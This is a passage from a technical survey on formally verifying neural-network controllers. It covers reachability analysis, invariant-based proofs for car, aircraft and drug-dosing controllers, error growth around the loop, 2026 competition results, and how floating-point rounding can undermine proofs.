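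These results are consistent because the tools analysed different loops. Holding a command can help a controller meet a requirement. For example, suppose the plant dx/dt = u has the controller u = −x and starts at x = 1. If the controller holds its command for one second, the state moves at a constant rate of −1 and reaches 0. With continuous feedback, the command weakens as x shrinks, and after one second the state is still at e^(−1), or about 0.368. Only the loop that holds its command meets a requirement that x be below 0.1 after one second.

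The pendulum may behave similarly, since a held torque is computed from an earlier and possibly larger angle. If the real controller runs on a digital computer with a fixed sampling period, the sample-and-hold result is the relevant one.

The choice made no difference for the cruise controller, two controllers for the TORA cart or a navigating robot, which immrax also verified. Sasaki and colleagues mention attitude control of a rigid body as another problem where the choice matters, but they report immrax's verdict as falsified in the results table and as verified in the text.

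### Controllers that choose from a list

VerticalCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid climbing or descending. Its output is one of nine advisories, so a small change in the state can switch the output to a different advisory.

The competition version has nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Every second, the system selects the network for the previous advisory and gives it the relative altitude, the aircraft's climb rate and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. The network returns nine scores, and the highest score determines the new advisory. The pilot then chooses an acceleration that fits the advisory, often from three possible values. For ten seconds, the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically, whatever the pilot chooses.

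A verifier has to follow several possibilities at once:

- As with the quadrotor's eight actions, the set splits where states lead to different advisories.
- Each part may need a different network at the next step.
- With three accelerations to choose from at each of ten steps, there are up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of pilot decisions.

In principle, exact stars suit this problem well because the whole loop is piecewise linear, despite its mode switches. Advisory i is selected where its score is at least as high as each of the other eight, which adds eight linear constraints to a star. For a fixed acceleration, the aircraft's motion over one second is also linear. The difficulty is the number of cases, as it is for ReLU neurons.

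None of the tools in 2026 solved the full problem. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom programs for it, and CROWN-Reach checked at each step that only one advisory was possible. All three fixed the pilot's behaviour in advance. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, they proved the loop safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

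Even a proof for this second pilot would not cover every pilot, because the worst choice at each step does not necessarily produce the worst sequence of choices. Moving closer now may trigger a different advisory later.

### Proving an invariant first

A reachability tool has to follow the plant and network together at every step. The alternative is to find an invariant, a set of states that the loop can never leave. If the invariant contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, the loop is safe for unlimited time.

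*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a general method of this kind called VerSAILLE. It starts with a control envelope, a rule specifying which commands are allowed in each state. A user proves in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that every controller following the envelope is safe. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can express programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations.

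*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates the steps with a simple car. Its position p must stay positive, and the controller chooses the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds.

1. The envelope allows any v with p + Tv > 0.
2. Until the next decision, the position lies between p and p + Tv. Both are positive, so the car is safe during this time and p > 0 still holds at the end. The same argument applies after every later decision, which makes p > 0 an invariant.
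3. The network must therefore satisfy one condition: if p > 0, its output v must satisfy p + Tv > 0.
4. A network verifier looks for an input that breaks the condition. If there is none, the car is safe forever.

The last step doesn't involve time or differential equations, because the theorem prover has already handled the plant, which can be nonlinear and can switch between modes. Teuber and colleagues prove that the method is sound for a large class of networks, including sigmoid networks, as long as the network verifier is sound.

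### Curved conditions on ReLU networks

The condition is rarely as simple as in this example. In the cruise-control model of Teuber and colleagues, the lead car drives at constant speed, and the invariant requires a gap of at least v²/(2B), enough for an emergency stop, where v is the relative speed and B the strongest braking. The network may choose another acceleration only if the gap will still be large enough after the next T seconds. The resulting condition combines quadratic inequalities, while most network verifiers accept only linear ones.

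Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, an algorithm that splits the question by input region. It uses OVERT's method to replace the nonlinear conditions with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, then passes the resulting linear questions to the star-set verifier nnenum. Any counterexample nnenum finds lies in a polytope on which the network is linear. On that polytope, Mosaic replaces the network with the linear function and uses an SMT solver to check the original nonlinear condition. The solver's problem has only as many variables as the network has inputs.

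This makes the check sound and complete for ReLU networks with polynomial conditions. N³V, the program that implements it, supports only ReLU, although the theory behind VerSAILLE also covers smooth networks.

N³V showed that a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons broke its condition on about 3% of the inputs, and some of these errors led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network with more runs from the unsafe regions. N³V then took 124 seconds to prove the condition everywhere except for gaps below 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1, where a backup controller can brake. Outside this region, the guarantee holds for unlimited time.

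On 0.009% of the same state space, the closed-loop tool NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for one control period of 0.1 seconds. Three other closed-loop tools, CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR, returned "unknown". The comparison shows how much a known invariant helps, but N³V's running time excludes the human work of finding and proving the invariant. That work is needed only once for each plant model, even if the controller is retrained.

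The method also works for collision-avoidance networks with six layers of 45 neurons, which are larger than those in the competition. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that other researchers had proved safe, and they considered only intruders in level flight. The networks satisfied the condition for two of the eight previous advisories they examined, "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six networks had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one case, the network issued a descend advisory to a climbing aircraft, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

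One of the two proofs, for the "do not climb" network, required exactness because the linear approximation produced false counterexamples that only the final check of the curved conditions ruled out.

### An antibiotic controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, so its concentration in the blood must never exceed a limit C_safe. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. It receives the concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose every 12 hours.

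The concentration from a single dose D after time t is

C(D, t) = D · kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ and kₑ describe how quickly the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume in which it spreads. The formula is curved in t but proportional to D. Its highest value is therefore K·D, where K is a fixed number for each patient. If the current concentration is c and the network chooses the dose f(c), the condition is

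c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe

The proof is by induction over the doses. Each dose has peaked by the time the next one is given, so the concentration from earlier doses can only fall after that. The new dose adds at most K·f(c), and the condition keeps the total below the limit until the next decision.

Sirman and colleagues proved this step in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks proofs written by a person. The condition is linear in c and f(c), so the ReLU verifier Marabou can check it. Vehicle, a specification language, translates the condition for both Rocq and Marabou. K contains exponentials, so Vehicle receives fractions slightly above and below them, and the Rocq proof must justify these bounds.

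The theorem is general, but the network check uses the constants of a particular patient. The plant is also much simpler than a real body, because it treats the body as a single compartment. The formal definition of total concentration counts only the controller's doses and leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start. The condition on the network does include this initial drug, so the informal argument still works if its concentration only falls.

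### What the user has to provide

Invariant-based verification requires a plant model, a set of initial states, an invariant, and a proof that the invariant works. For aircraft collision avoidance, a suitable proof already existed, but Sirman and colleagues had to develop their own and describe the time this took as a significant drawback. The resulting condition must also have a form that the network verifier accepts.

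The network must then satisfy the condition throughout the invariant, including in states that the loop may never reach. A failed check does not prove that the loop is unsafe, because the envelope may forbid harmless commands. The method is therefore complete for the condition on the network, but not for the safety of the loop. Users can limit the check to the range of states used in training, but the guarantee then covers only runs that stay within that range.

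An invariant can show that a control loop avoids unsafe states, but not that the controller achieves its purpose. A network that prescribes almost no vancomycin would pass the safety check but leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

Showing that a loop reaches its goal requires a different kind of certificate. Li and colleagues describe how to check a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If V decreases at every step, the state approaches the goal. For the second toy loop, V(x) = x² works because x − tanh(x) is closer to zero than x is, except at zero itself, where V stays the same. A verifier therefore needs a small tolerance around that point.

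The verifier α,β-CROWN can use linear relaxation and splitting to check such conditions for nonlinear plants and smooth networks. Replacing a long reachability analysis with a one-step condition therefore helps approximate methods as well as exact ones. The user still has to supply V or train a second network to represent it.

Finally, the model has to match the system in which the controller operates. Prebet and colleagues proved an envelope for a car that follows another car on a highway. They worked from the written specification of a public case study, in which the controller can brake, idle or accelerate. In the accompanying simulator, however, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would accelerate to 15 when told to brake.

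The proof did not apply to the networks supplied with the case study, so Prebet and colleagues trained a new one whose actions matched the specification. N³V found the new network unsafe after 3.6 hours, and the counterexamples led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment.

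## How approximation error grows around the loop, and what it costs

Checking an invariant takes only one turn of the loop, but without an invariant, a reachability tool has to follow the loop for its whole time horizon. As Li and colleagues describe, the tool repeats a one-step over-approximation, starting each step from the set it computed in the previous one. If that set contains states the real loop never visits, the tool follows them too, and the next approximation adds more.

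### Ten turns of the first toy loop

In the first toy loop, x' = x + u with u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the true state reaches 0 after one step and stays there. Suppose a tool bounds the state with an interval after every step, and the current interval is [−r, r]. Interval arithmetic then gives [−2r, 2r] for the next state. The triangle around ReLU gives [−r/2, r/2] if the lower lines have slope 1/2, and [−r, r] if they have slope 1, which is CROWN's standard choice here.

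| Step | True set | Triangle, slope 1/2 | Triangle, slope 1 | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | 0 | ±0.5 | ±1 | ±2 |
| 2 | 0 | ±0.25 | ±1 | ±4 |
| 5 | 0 | ±0.031 | ±1 | ±32 |
| 10 | 0 | ±0.001 | ±1 | ±1,024 |

All three approximations are sound, but they differ by at most a factor of four after one step and by a factor of about a million after ten. If states beyond 1.5 are unsafe, both triangle versions prove the loop safe for any number of steps, while interval arithmetic fails at the first step.

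Real loops also have an error that doesn't shrink with the set, such as a disturbance or the remainder of a polynomial. If each step multiplies the radius by a and adds e, the radius follows

r_next = a·r + e

If a is below 1, the radius settles at e/(1 − a). If a = 1, it grows by e at every step, and if a is above 1, it grows exponentially. In the toy loop with a disturbance of up to 0.1, for example, the true radius is 0.1 after every step. The radius computed using the triangle with slope 1/2 settles at 0.2, while the one computed using the triangle with slope 1 reaches 2 after ten steps.

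The factor a depends on both the loop and the method. For the same controller, a is 1/2 and 1 for the two triangle versions and 2 for interval arithmetic.

In the second toy loop, where u = −tanh(x), interval arithmetic gives a radius of about 10.7 after ten steps. The command never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the radius can grow by at most 1 per step. A piecewise linear hard tanh would limit the growth in the same way, because its output is also bounded. Linear relaxation gives the exact range at every step of this loop, ±0.238 after the first step and ±0.004 after the second.

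### When the set has the wrong shape

Entesari and Fazlyab distinguish two sources of conservatism. Propagation error comes from approximating the functions in the loop, while shape mismatch error comes from storing the result in a shape that doesn't fit it. The toy loops have only propagation error, because their true sets are intervals.

The wrapping effect comes from this mismatch, and a cart on a spring shows how quickly it can build up. The cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ follow dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁, so a set of states rotates about the origin at one radian per second without changing size. A tool can compute this motion exactly, but if it draws an upright box around a square that has rotated by an angle θ (up to 90 degrees), the box is cos θ + sin θ times as wide as the square.

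For one second, this factor is 1.38. After 20 seconds, with a new box each second, the width has grown by a factor of 644, although the true set is as small as it was at the start. A square that extends 0.05 in each direction would end up in a box that extends 32.

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* notes that early methods for closed loops often had large over-approximation errors. Several techniques reduce these errors, but each takes more computation.

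### Boxing less often

Akinwande and colleagues call the step-by-step method concrete reachability. The alternative, symbolic reachability, expresses the state at every step in terms of the initial state and all the disturbances so far. This preserves the relations between variables and between different times. For the cart on a spring, a symbolic method combines the 20 turns into one turn of 20 radians and draws a single box 1.32 times as wide as the square.

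The disadvantage of the symbolic version is the size of the problem. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes both versions for a ReLU controller and a nonlinear plant enclosed between piecewise linear bounds. In the concrete version, a mixed-integer program finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable after one step, and these values form the box for the next step. The symbolic version puts several steps into one program. For a controller with 100 ReLU neurons, such as the cruise controller, the network alone needs up to 100 binary variables in a one-step program and up to 5,000 in a program for all 50 turns.

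As a middle option, *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) analyses s steps at a time, draws a box, and continues from there, so the program contains only s copies of the controller. In the spring example, drawing a box every five seconds instead of every second reduces the growth factor from 644 to 2.4. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) also notes that covering more steps at once tightens the bounds but takes more computation.

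Symbolic methods don't help if the approximation itself removes the dependence on the initial state. In the first toy loop, the triangle with slope 1/2 bounds the next state by the constants −0.5 and 0.5. The initial state doesn't appear in these bounds, so there is no dependence to carry into the second step.

### Splitting the initial set and shortening the steps

Splitting the initial set reduces both kinds of error. Dividing the first toy loop's interval at zero gives the exact answer at every later step. But for the cart on a spring, each small square still grows by a factor of 644, so splitting reduces only the starting width. To limit the added width to the width of the original square, a tool that draws a box every second would need about 644 pieces per side, or 415,000 squares. With four state variables instead of two, the same number per side would give 170 billion pieces.

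It therefore makes sense to split only where it helps. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) bounds the error of interval methods with contraction theory, the study of how quickly nearby trajectories approach each other or separate. The proof assumes that the controller updates its commands continuously instead of holding them between samples.

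Shorter time steps improve the approximation of the plant's motion. If a tool truncates the Taylor series in time after the third-order term, the error of one step is proportional to the fourth power of its length, so halving the step reduces the error per step by a factor of 16. The tool then needs twice as many steps to cover the same time, so the total error falls by a factor of about eight if earlier errors don't grow.

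But shorter steps can increase the error if the tool draws a new box after each one. In the spring example, drawing a box every 0.1 seconds raises the growth over 20 seconds from a factor of 644 to a factor of 74 million. A tool can avoid this by using shorter steps only to follow the plant and drawing boxes less often. It can't lengthen the control period, though, because that would change the loop being verified.

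### The 2026 competition

In July 2026, Sasaki and colleagues published the results of the yearly competition, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach were tested on 12 problems on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach and immrax use linear relaxation, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. None of the four is described as computing the exact output set of a ReLU controller. NNV, which has an exact mode, was entered in 2025 but not in 2026.

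The table gives the time for each successful proof on some of the problems. A dash means that Sasaki and colleagues report no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | unknown |
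| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | – | no proof |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| CartPole | 227 s, smaller initial set | unknown | – | – |

CORA was by far the fastest on the quadrotor but failed on the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified. Sasaki and colleagues say they don't intend to rank the tools and that the choice of problems may favour some of them. CORA's developers also tuned its settings for each problem, and immrax analysed different loops because it assumes continuous feedback.

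Running times depend on the software as well as the method. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's time on one problem fell from 232 to 66 seconds, mainly because its developers rewrote the libraries for Taylor models. The four tools' verdicts hardly changed over the same period.

Violations were much easier to prove than safety. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each needed less than seven seconds to show that an airplane controller with 12 state variables violates its requirement. One violating run is enough, so the tool starts from a single state and little error accumulates around the loop.

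The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools that verify networks in isolation can handle larger ones, and suggest that the repeated interaction between network and plant causes some of the difficulty.

In the previous year's report, Manzanas Lopez et al. (2025) give the same contradictory verdicts for immrax on attitude control and add that immrax found counterexamples, so a violation is the more likely reading. It would affect only the loop with continuous feedback, since the other three tools proved the sample-and-hold version safe.

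### Quadrotor, docking and CartPole

Over 50 control steps, the quadrotor has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. Its initial position and velocity can each vary by 0.4 in either direction along three axes. CROWN-Reach divided this initial set into 1,024 parts, which explains much of its running time. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for an initial set with 1% of the width in each of the six dimensions. Simulations suggest that the controller also meets the requirement from the full set, so JuliaReach's "unknown" result there is probably due to conservatism.

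No tool verified the spacecraft docking problem. Besides the rapid growth of CORA's set, Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear requirement, which limits the speed to

0.2 + 0.002054 · (distance to the other spacecraft)

The initial set leaves very little room for either kind of error. At its nearest corner, both coordinates are 70, so the distance is 99 and the speed limit is 0.403. Both velocity components can be 0.28 there, which gives a speed of 0.396. The margin is therefore 0.007, less than 2% of the limit, before the controller acts. JuliaReach proved the requirement after halving the range of initial velocities, which raises the margin to 0.205.

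CartPole requires a controller to balance a pole on a cart. After eight seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero for two more seconds. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 turns of the loop. CORA succeeded after reducing the initial set to 40% of its width in each of its four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of its volume. CROWN-Reach's only "unknown" result is for a problem listed as "Balancing", which is presumably CartPole.

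Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the analysis more conservative. If the method preserves the loop's stabilising effect well enough that errors halve every second, or every 50 steps, then a in the formula for the radius is about 0.986. The radius then settles at about 73 times the error added in a single step. To keep it below 0.001, a tool can add an error of at most about 0.000014 per step.

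### Training a controller to be easier to verify

An engineer can also reduce the error by changing the controller. In the first toy loop, for example, the controller

u = ReLU(1 − x) − 1

returns the same command −x for every state in [−1, 1]. Its only neuron has the input 1 − x, which is never negative there, so linear relaxation treats it exactly and finds that the next state is 0. With the original controller, the same method gave [−0.5, 0.5]. How easy a network is to verify therefore depends on its weights as well as the function it computes.

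Training can favour such weights. As described earlier, Ivanov and colleagues limited the size of the weights in a Mountain Car controller, and Huang and colleagues retrained a controller to have a smaller Lipschitz constant. Set-based training is more direct. It represents the uncertainty about each training state as a set, passes the whole set through the network, and updates the weights based on the result. It can then penalise a network whose outputs vary widely over the set, even if its output at the centre is good.

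The navigation problem tests this idea. A robot starts near (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle with corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2) and be near the origin after six seconds. Two controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning and the other from set-based training.

CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and had to split the initial set repeatedly. For the controller with set-based training, it took 2.3 seconds, about 180 times less. CROWN-Reach also took a sixth of the time for that controller and split the initial set into 25 parts instead of 640. JuliaReach proved the requirement only for the controller with set-based training.

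These results come from a single pair of networks. CORA's developers also helped develop set-based training, which may be one reason CORA gained the most. Sasaki and colleagues don't compare how well the two controllers drive beyond meeting the requirement, so we can't tell whether making the controller easier to verify made it drive worse.

A network that is easy to analyse can still be unsafe. In the double pendulum problem, tools found violations for the controller labelled "more robust", while two of them proved the "less robust" one safe. The "more robust" controller has to meet a stricter limit on the angles and velocities, so these results aren't a fair comparison of the two.

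### The TORA controllers

To verify the ReLU controller for TORA, the cart with the rotating weight, JuliaReach had to divide the initial set into 240 boxes and took 66 seconds. For the controllers listed as "tanh" and "sigmoid", it needed no splitting and took between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds each. At first glance, these results suggest that ReLU controllers are harder to verify than smooth ones.

The "tanh" controller probably consists mostly of ReLU neurons. Sasaki and colleagues first describe both controllers as having sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, but they later call one of them the "ReLU/tanh controller". JuliaReach's *Translational Oscillations by a Rotational Actuator (TORA)*, the documentation of the benchmark code, lists ReLU in all its hidden layers and tanh only at the output. The documentation isn't fully reliable, since it gives the controllers six inputs when the plant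 has only four state variables, but the name of the network file is consistent with it on this point. The other controller uses the sigmoid throughout.

If so, a network with ReLU hidden layers was among the two easy cases. The problems also differ in other ways:

| | ReLU controller | Other two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the initial set | 0.1 in all four directions | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02 |
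| Control period | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Time horizon | 20 s, or 20 turns | 5 s, or 10 turns |
| Requirement | all four variables stay within ±2 | two variables reach a goal region |

The initial set for the ReLU controller has about 417 times the volume of the one used for the other two controllers. JuliaReach divided it into 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 boxes with widths of 0.025, 0.025, 0.033 and 0.02, so each box is close in size to the other controllers' entire initial set. Each box took about 0.27 seconds, roughly twice as long as a complete proof for one of the other controllers, and the ReLU problem has twice as many turns of the loop. The differences in initial set and horizon could therefore explain most of JuliaReach's result, even if the activation function had no effect.

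Other tools produced a different order. The table adds NNV's 2025 results, with the number of boxes in brackets where a report mentions splitting.

| Tool | ReLU | ReLU with tanh output | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 9.0 s | 2.4 s | 4.7 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s (12) | 5.9 s | 7.1 s |
| immrax | – | 0.04 s | 0.04 s |
| JuliaReach | 66 s (240) | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| NNV, 2025 | 25 s | 64 s (768) | 118 s (384) |

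The ReLU controller was the slowest for CORA and JuliaReach but the fastest for CROWN-Reach and NNV. Manzanas Lopez et al. mention splitting only for the two controllers that JuliaReach could verify without it.

### Isolating the effect of the activation function

JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)* provides a much closer comparison. It analyses a ReLU and a tanh controller, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, using the same plant, initial set, requirement and settings. JuliaReach verified both, and computing the reachable sets took 0.391 seconds for ReLU and 0.395 for tanh.

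This suggests that the activation function made no difference to the running time here, but it is one run with one network of each kind. The time also doesn't show how tight the sets were, because in JuliaReach a loose set can take as long to compute as a tight one if the tool doesn't split it. Since JuliaReach approximates both networks, the comparison leaves out the main advantage of ReLU, that it can be analyzed exactly.

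A controlled experiment would fix the plant, initial set, control period, horizon and requirement. For each activation function, researchers would train several networks of the same size to imitate the same conventional controller, using the same data but different random starting weights. They would vary the starting weights because two networks can return the same commands and still differ in how easy they are to verify. Before the comparison, they would check that all the networks control the plant about equally well and record their Lipschitz constants.

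The plants for such an experiment already exist. In *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, Huang suggested ReachNN's test plants as benchmarks, with controllers that have three or four hidden layers. A version with hard tanh would help separate the effect of smoothness from that of bounded outputs.

Each tool would then analyse all the networks with the same settings and without splitting. The main measurement would be the width of the computed set at each step relative to the width of many simulated runs, which shows how quickly the error grows. The second would be the largest initial set for which the proof succeeds. On a linear plant, exact star sets could replace the simulations for the ReLU and hard tanh networks and give the true width. A difference between two groups of networks would be evidence that the activation function matters if it were clearly larger than the differences within each group.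 The test would need several tools, because an effect seen in only one could come from how that tool approximates the function.

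## Whether a proof over the real numbers holds for the running controller

All the methods so far treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the computer that runs it stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after almost every operation. This can undermine a proof in three ways. The verifier also rounds, so it can reach a wrong conclusion about the real-number network. The deployed network rounds in its own way, so its commands differ slightly from the ones in the proof. The library routines that compute sigmoid and tanh also introduce errors.

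### How rounding can switch a neuron off

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format, which most machine-learning libraries use by default, keeps about seven decimal digits, and the 64-bit format keeps about 16.

Suppose a computer kept only three digits and a ReLU neuron had to add 100, 0.4, −100 and −0.2. The exact sum is 0.2, so the neuron should be on. The computed sum depends on the order of the additions:

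| Order | Running total | Output of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 100 + 0.4 − 100 − 0.2 | 100, 0, −0.2 | 0 (off) |
| 100 − 100 + 0.4 − 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2 (on) |

In the first row, 100.4 needs four digits, so the computer rounds it to 100 and loses the 0.4. Real formats lose digits in the same way. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. On parallel processors, it can change from run to run.

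ReLU is continuous, so if rounding wrongly switches a neuron on or off, the neuron's output changes by no more than the rounding error in its input. That error is usually tiny. When n products are added in any order, a standard bound on the error is about n · ε times the sum of their absolute values, where ε is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. If a neuron adds 20 products and an offset, none larger than 1 in magnitude, the error is at most about 0.00003. Rounding error matters more when later layers have large weights, when the network chooses from a list of actions, or when the proof has almost no margin.

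### When the verifier rounds

Exact star analysis uses linear programs to make many decisions, such as whether a neuron's range crosses zero or whether a star is empty. Solvers normally run these programs in floating point and allow a small tolerance on the constraints. If the solver wrongly reports that a star of unsafe states is empty, the verifier discards the star and may return "safe". An exact set contains no extra states that could compensate for this error.

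Such errors have occurred in complete verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes how Zombori and colleagues built a network in 2021 that exploits numerical errors in a verifier's mixed-integer solver. In a later test on this kind of network, DeepPoly, which propagates linear bounds much as CROWN does, gave the right answer. RefinePoly gave the wrong one because the mixed-integer programming it adds to DeepPoly, which was meant to make the method complete, also made it unsound. The 64-bit version of β-CROWN, which is complete but uses branch and bound, also gave the right answer, so completeness itself was not the problem.

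### Library routines for smooth activations

Computing ReLU takes only a comparison, so it adds no rounding error. The C language leaves the exact results of tanh and similar functions to each library, so the same controller can return slightly different commands when compiled with a different library. The verifier also computes values of tanh to draw lines above and below the curve, and if its library returns a value that is slightly too low, the upper line can pass below the curve.

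Even simple smooth functions can lose basic properties in floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. A verifier that assumes the function never decreases would be slightly wrong about the running code.

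One remedy is a correctly rounded library such as CORE-MATH, whose algorithms have formal proofs. Such a library always returns the floating-point number nearest to the true value, so the verifier can allow for a known, tiny error in each activation. For a 32-bit function with one input, an engineer can also test all 4.3 billion possible inputs.

The most direct approach is to verify the controller's code instead of the mathematical network. Manino and colleagues tested this on 912 C programs with known correct verdicts, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Eight general-purpose software verifiers gave correct verdicts for 11% of the programs on average and incorrect ones for 3%, so about one in five definite verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Giving them the code of functions such as tanh did not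 visibly improve the results.

### Networks that behave differently after deployment

*No Soundness in the Real World* tests whether guarantees proved for a network over the real numbers still hold for the deployed network. The researchers modified a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions. For the order-dependent versions, they used eight environments that combined two software libraries, two processor types and two batch sizes (the number of images processed together). A modified network could classify 98.11% of the test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another, with the same weights.

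In a test on 100 images, all ten verifier set-ups detected the easiest modification, but none detected the one based on precision or the hardest one based on order. The hardest order-based modification never changed the network's behaviour in the eight environments, although another permissible order of additions would have.

These results show that a sound proof about the real-number network is not automatically a proof about the deployed one. The networks were designed to deceive, so the results don't measure how often proofs about ordinary controllers fail. The risk is greatest when an engineer verifies a network from a source they don't trust.

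### Incorrect verdicts in the competitions

Unintended differences between computers also affected the 2025 competition for network verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, violating the requirement on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ when checking counterexamples. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the main track, with the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues.

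| Tool | 2025, strict | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The tolerance raised the 2025 total from 62 to 495. All the additional cases were "safe" verdicts that conflicted with a counterexample accepted only because of the tolerance. Most came from SobolBox, whose "safe" verdicts are not proofs because it estimates a network's outputs from samples. For the other tools, the total rose from 7 to 58.

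A tolerance can make two opposite verdicts both correct, because one tool may prove the original requirement while another finds a violation of the relaxed one. In 2026, a counterexample's input therefore had to meet its conditions exactly. If the output missed its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still earned points, but the counterexample did not count against tools that had proved the network safe.

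The 2026 figures include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they do not measure rounding errors. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 incorrect results, partly because of a bug in the code that writes its counterexamples. Of nnenum's 58 incorrect results, 54 came from sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, so errors also occur with small networks.

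Two benchmarks in the competition test verifiers for soundness. One of them, SAT ReLU, turns logical formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, much like the translation used to prove NP-completeness. Half of its 100 problems have a violation. In 2026, CORA gave one incorrect result and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gave 14.

SoundnessBench contains violations that are hard to find with the usual search methods. If a tool misses one, an error in its bounds may lead it to report a false proof. Every problem had a violation in 2025, but the 2026 version also includes safe problems. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on its 60 problems, and α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, gave one.

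Developers can also compare computed sets with simulations. Xie and Alanwar did this for all their certified results and found no violations. Such tests are good at finding programming errors, but they can miss a rounding error that affects only a few states.

### Rounding outward

Interval arithmetic can account for its own rounding by always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. On the three-digit computer, 100 + 0.4 becomes [100, 101]. Subtracting 100 gives [0, 1], and subtracting 0.2 gives [−0.2, 0.8]. This interval contains both the exact sum, 0.2, and the rounded result, −0.2.

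With the other order, however, no step needs rounding, so the interval is [0.2, 0.2]. It contains the real-number network's output but not the −0.2 that a deployed network may compute. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves the general result that outward rounding always covers the exact value, and that it also covers the deployed value if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as a deterministic deployment. If the order is unknown or varies, coverage of the deployed value is not guaranteed.

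The bound that holds for any order avoids this problem but can be much looser. On the three-digit computer, each rounding changes a number by at most 0.5%, so for these four terms the bound is about 3 × 0.005 × 200.6, or 3. This guarantees only that the sum lies between about −2.8 and 3.2. The bound is far tighter for sums without large terms that cancel.

Taylor models suit outward rounding because they already include an error interval. When a tool rounds a coefficient of the polynomial, it can add the largest possible effect of that rounding to the interval. This works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and the tool can keep doing it through the plant and around the control loop. But every part of the tool has to round outward. In CROWN-Reach, for example, rigorous arithmetic in the plant analysis would not correct a rounding error in the network's linear bounds.

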